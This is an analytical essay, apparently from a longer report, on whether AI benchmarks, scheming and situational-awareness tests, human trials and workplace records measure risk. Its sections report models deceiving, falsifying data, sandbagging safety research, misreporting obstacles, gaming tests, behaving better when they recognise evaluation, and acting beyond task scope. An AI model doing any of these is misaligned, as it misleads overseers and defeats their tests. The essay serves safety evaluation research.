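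METR also tested tasks that require judgement, because research involves deciding what is worth doing as well as writing code. The question had become more pressing two weeks earlier, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. Models did worse than people at rating the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tasks in its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

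It is less clear how well the models designed evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful, or if the harsher judgement covers a different set of designs. Either way, models had improved at the task, but there is no good evidence that METR would have used their designs.

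This account is second-hand and has at least one error. It gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but it was seven. Its description of the judgement tasks therefore deserves less confidence than METR's published values for earlier models.

Models may lag on open-ended tasks because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Without a reliable trend for them, the 3.6-month figure applies only to tasks with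 clear answers.

### Does the chart measure anything useful?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or become dangerous. He thinks the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of its peers. METR's own paper lists several ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, none of the tasks involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of limited resources. These omissions matter when assessing takeover risk, because an AI system attempting a takeover would face opponents and might not get a second chance.

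METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. Companies' own records are consistent with these findings. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

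The defence is that the chart was always meant to show the rate of progress. The METR researcher considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than any one model's horizon, and says he has no idea whether the true horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons differed greatly. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because models perceive images poorly.

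This answers Witkin's claim that we can learn nothing of substance from the chart, but it does not show that a 16-hour horizon applies to every kind of work. The relation between task length and difficulty does not hold even for every set of software tasks. OpenAI found that price did not correlate with models' success rates on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid programming jobs, although a job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes.

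Having few tasks can also skew the results. In the original version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* explains that the model failed everything in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the curve down. That range had only six samples, mostly from hacking competitions, so the model's horizon depended heavily on its weakness in one field. METR's researcher concedes that the original number of tasks was enough at first but became a problem as models improved.

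Training on similar tasks, by contrast, can inflate scores. METR's researcher admits that this is hard to prevent, because developers can turn any task that a program can grade into training material. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic graded tasks than the developers themselves use. The judgement tasks in the November update partly address this, because developers can't easily train on work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

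### How far errors in human times matter

The reply that METR measures the trend better than the level depends on the human times. On November 29, 2026 ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by recalculating the results with uncertain human times, where METR had treated each time as exactly known. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable:

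| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Include people's failed attempts | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| Shift all human times by as much as people typically differ | Horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |

Failed attempts matter because someone who gives up after six hours would probably have needed longer than that to finish the task. METR left such attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If that is right, including all of them would make the tasks look longer than they are, and the true correction would be smaller than 28–47%.

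Simple arithmetic explains why the trend survives. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, every horizon changes by that factor:

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

If all the horizons were wrong by the same factor, the line on the chart would move up or down but keep its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, models would reach any given horizon about five months earlier or later than the chart shows.

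Errors that grow with the length of the task do change the slope. METR's researcher thought the effect would be small because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks took people twice as long as METR thought, while the shortest times were right, there would be 14.3 doublings, and the doubling time would be only about 7% shorter.

The same error matters much more for recent progress. A rise in the horizon from one hour to 16 is only four doublings, but it would be five if the 16 hours were really 32, and three if they were really eight. The researcher's colleague Tom Cunningham raised this concern because most of METR's longer tasks had no measured human times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. The problem is more serious for TH2, which relies on estimated times for even longer tasks.

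ErnestScribbler could not test for one error of this kind. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. Testing for this would require METR to release more data about who attempted which tasks. The reanalysis is also a new blog post by a pseudonymous writer who used AI to write nearly all the code, though the code is public.

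Even with perfect human times, a tenfold increase in time horizon may not always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. He replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve, which predicted the results better. The curve was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

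This may explain some of the rapid growth since 2024. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was about five minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so models crossed most of the flat region during that period. A modest improvement in ability could have produced several doublings. Above 30 minutes the curve was close to a straight line, which makes later doublings easier to compare with one another. Fithian recommends that testers publish diagnostic plots with every set of horizons, especially as they add longer tasks. The November update has an appendix on diagnostics.

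Forecasts are even more sensitive to the trend than the chart is. The 2025 paper's straight-line projection reached a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Reaching that from 16 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, which would take two years at the original doubling time of seven months but little more than a year at four months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also allows the doubling time to change as tasks get longer. According to METR's researcher, varying that one assumption can move the group's date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and METR's data provide little evidence about which value is right.

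## Tests of deception and situational awareness

Deception and situational awareness are harder to track than hacking skill, which raises a model's score on a hacking test unless the model holds back. A model that is better at deception may look more honest. Situational awareness includes the ability to tell a test from real use, and a model that recognises an honesty test can behave honestly until the test ends. As models improve at either ability, their behaviour in tests becomes a less reliable guide to their behaviour elsewhere. TakeOverBench tracks situational awareness but has no row for deception.

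### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024, with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some test whether a model knows facts about language models or about itself. Others test whether it can recognise text it wrote, predict its own behaviour, or tell whether a prompt comes from an internal evaluation or a real user. The dataset also includes instructions that a model can follow correctly only if it knows what it is.

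People can't answer such questions from their own experience, so the researchers had them role-play a language model to set the human baseline. The chance score depends on how many options each question has. All 16 models in the original study beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell far short of the human baseline on some tasks. In April 2026 the highest score on TakeOverBench was 85%, for Claude Opus 4.5.

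A high score is good evidence that a model can work out its situation when asked. It is weaker evidence of how often the model does so without being asked, in the middle of another task, which matters more for whether other tests can be trusted.

### Scheming tests

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for it, puts models in simulated workplaces where deception would help them reach a goal. Huang and colleagues recount that several frontier models in Apollo's early tests recognised such opportunities, acted to preserve themselves, and often kept up the deception when questioned afterwards.

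A secret agenda is hard to observe, so OpenAI and Apollo counted "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

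Some rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. Some evidence supports this worry. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's reasoning about being evaluated. At least part of the low rate therefore depended on the model reasoning that it was being tested.

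Apollo has continued to test new models but has used different scenarios, so the results do not form a series. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo had three days with a near-final version of the model and used six environments. In one, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100 runs. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. In its answers to some follow-up questions, however, it repeated false claims to a person or withheld corrections.

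OpenAI's own tests cover more ordinary kinds of dishonesty. One measures how often a model misrepresents its work on coding tasks, for example by claiming to have checked something it hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model needs a search tool that isn't available, and Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention this in its answer. The next release lost some of this improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work.

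### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a 2025 OpenAI training experiment, the share of cases showing signs of it rose from 2% to 20.6%. That September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such signs about 13% of the time in Anthropic's tests, much more than earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Later figures come mostly from OpenAI's models.

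| Model | Setting | Signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's scheming tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests and effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scheming tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated continuations of real coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated continuations of the same tasks | 9.6% |

Astra's awareness rate ranged from under 10% to over 50% depending on the setting, so a rate can't be interpreted without knowing which test produced it. The newer model showed more awareness in each setting, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The rise has not been perfectly steady, since a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed slightly less unprompted awareness than Sonnet 4.5 in tests of research sabotage.

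OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, explains that models' awareness of being tested tends to grow because more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent answers from simulated tools, made-up data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. A deception test can therefore go out of date even if nobody has leaked it and its scores are well below the maximum.

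Hobbhahn thought that situational awareness in an earlier experimental model came mainly from capability training, but that in Sonnet 4.5 it seemed to come mostly from alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well.

### How researchers detect awareness

Most of the figures above come from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Researchers have another model read this text and flag passages about being tested. OpenAI also looks for a broader category it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model's behaviour seems to follow from that reasoning, the test may not measure what the testers intended. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement relies on interpreting the text and does not establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

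This method misses awareness that a model doesn't put into words. The review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos behaved in ways that suggested awareness, with no trace of it in the model's reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed, but this would be expected whether the models were unaware of being tested or were aware and didn't say so. Anthropic has conceded that its own measures are imperfect. Its 2026 Risk Report, cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

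The method also produces false positives. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test and in similar real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Some of what researchers count as awareness is therefore a general suspicion that happens to be right during tests.

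Researchers can instead check how easy a test is to recognise. For its simulated coding tasks, OpenAI showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This measures how realistic the simulation is, but doesn't show whether Astra noticed the simulation in a particular run.

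### A model's guess about the purpose of a test

Hsu and Arnesen tested whether agents respect a warning or restriction they meet during their work. All six models did so less often in the test than in comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of what one might expect from models that recognise a safety test.

According to the researchers, a model's belief about the purpose of the test matters more than its awareness of being tested. Infobae reports that models that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings passed 61.3% of the time. Models that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions passed only 22.8%, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. In a separate experiment, telling models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised the pass rate substantially,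 and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar split for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of instruction-following than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. A single awareness rate combines both kinds of reasoning, although they have opposite effects on compliance.

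A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, reacted more strongly in a test that peralice (2026) published on November 11 in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Models were given a task in which they could take a forbidden shortcut, with or without a line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's result better than it first appears to, because the line also hints at what the test measures. The work took a couple of days and compared the models in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

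### Safety or concealment

A low deception score can come from an honest model or from a deceptive one that recognised the test. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test cases. If it deceives at rate d₁ in those cases and at rate d₀ in the rest, then

Observed rate = a × d₁ + (1 − a) × d₀

A model might never deceive when it recognises a test, but deceive 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 95% of the test cases, it will deceive in 1% of them, the same score as a model that deceives 1% of the time everywhere. If an earlier version recognised only 50% of the cases, the score will have fallen from 10% to 1% between versions, even though the model is no more honest in real use.

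A pass is less reassuring the more likely a deceptive model is to pass too. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and an honest model would pass the test 99% of the time. A pass should lower the tester's estimate to about 2% if a deceptive model would pass 20% of the time, but only to about 9% if it would pass 90% of the time.

Apollo likewise did not think Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment, given the high rates of awareness and the short testing period. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks, but was somewhat reassured by how visible the cheating was. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* quotes METR's warning that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer visible faults.

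Taken too far, this argument would prevent any result from being reassuring, because bad behaviour would count as evidence of misalignment and good behaviour as evidence of concealment. There is also some evidence that concealment does not fully explain good behaviour. In its simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found 53% fewer serious violations by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when it excluded every task where either model mentioned being tested, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement, although unstated awareness still might.

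A model can also get a low score by responding to an obvious cue, without recognising that it is being tested. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models a choice between a safe tool and a harmful one that would complete the same task. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time when the tool's name sounded harmful and 59.3% when it sounded innocent, even though the tool's function and the explicit warnings about it were identical. The lower figure reflects the name more than any consistent caution.

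High scores can also be hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulation, and in some runs the model created fake identities to deceive software developers outside the scope of its task. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes with good reason. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their limits, so a model's attacking only what it believes is fake is not much of a safeguard.

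These doubts now extend to capability scores. When GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, thezvi suspected that the model had detected the evaluation and deliberately underperformed. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements in its own biology evaluation. Sandbagging could explain the disagreement, but so could differences between the tests.

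### More realistic environments

The most direct response is to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and adds realistic computer systems. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them, while another model simulates its tools' responses.

Astra's 9.6% in simulated coding tasks, compared with 41.1% in Apollo's scenarios, suggests that realism helps. But the comparison is rough, because Apollo also built its scenarios to tempt the model. A situation can also be realistic in its details and still be unlikely to happen. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. Deception tests are especially likely to seem implausible, since they need a situation where lying would benefit the model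 and nobody seems to be looking.

### Reading model internals

Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active in a staged blackmail scenario. When Anthropic suppressed these representations, the model mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved more.

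This is better evidence than reading the chain of thought, because the researchers changed the model's awareness of being tested and observed the effect. The effect was limited, since Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models when these representations were suppressed. Anthropic suspected a fairly benign mechanism, in which recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, but could not rule out that awareness partly explained the low deception rates.

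The method depends on finding the right representations. Suppressing those that mark something as suspicious may also change how the model responds to real fraud, so an increase in misbehaviour may not show what the model would do in normal use. Outside testers usually cannot use this method on proprietary models. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought for only two of its three days of testing.

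### Observation in use

Observing models during real work avoids the problem of artificial settings, and it has exposed behaviour that tests missed. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute found no instances of the model sabotaging AI safety research. OpenAI's researchers later noticed Astra abandoning working solutions on safety tasks and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, recounts that OpenAI then built a test with matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items when the prompt described the work as safety research, and about 16% when the prompt described it as capabilities research.

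OpenAI's Marcus Williams had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly. Either way, observing the model led to a test that nobody had thought to run, and that test measured the effect.

OpenAI also uses "auditor" agents, AI systems that repeatedly alter a task to look for bad behaviour. These agents have caught models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such a finding is informative, but an audit that finds nothing is open to the same doubt as any other clean result.

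Observing models in real use is slow, and it makes them hard to compare because users and tasks change. Hsu and Arnesen partly solve this by matching test cases with real ones. Despite the gap they found, models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking models. However, the matching was approximate, and the comparison included only six models. Matching also works best for common events, such as a model meeting a warning. Serious deception may be so rare that there are no real cases to match, or too harmful to wait for.

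## Trials with people, workplace records and incidents

A model that behaves well in a staged test may behave differently in real work, and one with a high benchmark score may not be much use to the people it is supposed to help. Checking either requires evidence from outside the test environment. Researchers can run trials in which people use a model or talk to it, and companies can record how often AI agents finish the work that staff give them. Evidence also comes from occasional incidents in which an AI system does something harmful that nobody planned.

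Trials with people, workplace records and incidents include much that benchmarks leave out, such as people who misunderstand advice, vague instructions, broken tools and targets that nobody built for a test. This evidence is also the hardest to repeat. A tester can give every new model the same virology questions on the day it comes out, but a trial of beginners needs new beginners each time, because the last group has learned from taking part. Only the companies can publish their workplace records, and nobody can responsibly cause an incident in order to study it.

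### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

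Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers gave them goals but no protocols. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that can block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a standard laboratory virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

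The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and surveyed experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A standard formula shows how large a more sensitive trial would have to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

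n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. If AI raised the rate from 6.6% to 9.2%, a factor of 1.4, n would be about 1,700. That is more than 20 times the size of this trial, which already took over 22,000 hours of participants' time.

The AI group did somewhat better on measures of partial progress. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining all five tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

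Overall, AI probably helped somewhat, but far less than the models' benchmark scores suggested. The models available to participants included OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. But a beginner has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

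Poor use of the models may explain part of the difference, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. More practice with AI might still help, but the trial offers no clear evidence of this.

Hong and colleagues published on February 18, 2026. By then, every model available on the first day of the trial was at least 237 days old. Participants could also use OpenAI's GPT-5 from its release on August 7, 2025, but they had only about two weeks with it, and it was 195 days old at publication. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2026. The trial is still the best evidence on what mid-2025 models did for beginners, but it can't establish how much current models would help.

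### Persuading a model and persuading a person

Persuasion trials are easier to run than laboratory trials because people can take part online. They are also a useful check on MakeMeSay, the codeword game between two models, because a model can win that game without changing the target's views or getting it to give anything up.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

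| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it match the debaters' message length and speed, writing about 55 words after a delay of 92 seconds instead of its usual average of 294 words in under a second. The difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

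The likely explanation is that the AI presented more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly could not tell when a persuader had made things up. An AI system could therefore mislead people with little loss of persuasiveness, at least in a single conversation.

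This makes MakeMeSay look like a poor substitute for tests on people. Steering a conversation towards one word may take quite different skills from presenting many arguments quickly. The published scores also don't show whether the two tests rank models in the same order, because TakeOverBench's MakeMeSay results include no Claude model, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistently persuasive model in the human experiments.

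In the fourth experiment, people received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised the average by 6.6 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A brief effect might be enough for an AI system that needs someone to approve one request, but lasting political support would probably require repeated conversations, which the experiments did not test. The experiments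 also involved paid volunteers, strangers and small sums, so they are weak evidence about whether AI could recruit someone to make a large sacrifice or break the law.

Hackenburg and colleagues first published their results in June 2026, a month after their last experiment and about four months after Claude Opus 4.6 was released. Trials with people can be less out of date than the laboratory study if participants can join from home and finish in a few minutes.

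### What OpenAI's agents finish at work

Workplace records cover tasks that someone wanted done. In November 2026 OpenAI reported estimates of how often its agents succeeded at research tasks inside the company. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Results differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Some of the figures below come from OpenAI's summary, and the others come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

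| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Because of these differences, the average success rate can change even when the models don't. If monitoring made up 30% of the tasks and code for serving models the other 70%, the average would be 41%. If monitoring rose to 60%, the average would rise to 57% with no improvement in either kind of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the reported rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. These changes could also hide improvement, if researchers give better agents harder tasks.

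The scoring is also less certain than on a benchmark. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. These figures counted successes in which people had stepped in, including more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so combining the two sets into one trend would be a mistake.

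An agent that fails more than half of its longer tasks can still be valuable if someone discards the failures. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the agents. In a study inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI.

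Researchers still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models, and an outside experiment suggests why. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team that included Peter Kirgis gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data, and they finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the experiment covered only two cases. But it tested how well agents choose what to pursue, which automatically scored benchmarks mostly leave out.

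### Naam's thirtyfold gap

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task that AI can complete in real research. He compares the companies' records with time horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR tested, about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If a model with index E₀ has a horizon of h₀, a model with index E should therefore have a horizon of

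h = h₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5)

For example, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours, so a model five points ahead of it would have an 80% horizon of eight hours.

Naam then uses the companies' records to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark-based horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, or 41 times as long.

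Part of the gap may arise because the two measures use different people's working times. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experts, its 16 minutes could be as much as 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would shrink the gap from 33 times to about three. The gap would remain 33 times if the estimates refer to ordinary skilled programmers. OpenAI's September report doesn't specify which group it means, referring only to the time "a human" would take.

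The two measures also include different failures. METR checks that its tasks are clear and possible, but researchers sometimes make ambiguous or impossible requests, and the agents' tools sometimes break. If these problems ruin 15% of requests, whatever their length, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others (0.80/0.85) to succeed on 80% overall. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes on requests without these problems would have a measured 80% horizon of about eight minutes across all requests. Naam raises OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, so his estimate depends on how common he thinks they are.

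The trend also depends on the chosen success rate. The values in the table below come from drawing METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating every task in a group as having the group's middle length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2 times |
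| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest benchmark. The horizon at 80% success barely grew, which fits Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than forecasts predicted. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than the two-hour tasks it is based on. They are also unadjusted, so October's figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's estimate partly by coincidence.

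The gap remains at 50% success, where Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, more than seven times the 133 minutes implied by OpenAI's October records. Naam is therefore right that the benchmark horizons don't describe ordinary research work, but the factor of 33 can't be used to convert results for other tasks or models. METR measures how long a clear, automatically scored task can be before agents usually fail, whereas the records measure how often agents satisfy real requests. That standard is harder in some ways, but easier in others because researchers can choose tasks that suit the agents.

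Workplace records are probably the better guide to how an AI system would handle the messy parts of a takeover. But they don't set an upper limit on its ability, because researchers delegate work to get it done and may not spend the effort or money needed to get an agent's best performance.

### What the Hugging Face break-in revealed

Public hacking results gave little indication that OpenAI's models could break into Hugging Face, as they did in July 2026. Those results may have been accurate for the older models they covered, but newer models carried out a multi-step attack on a real company before any public benchmark had shown they could. In May, the UK AI Security Institute had given some warning by reporting faster progress. OpenAI's unpublished tests may have provided more warning.

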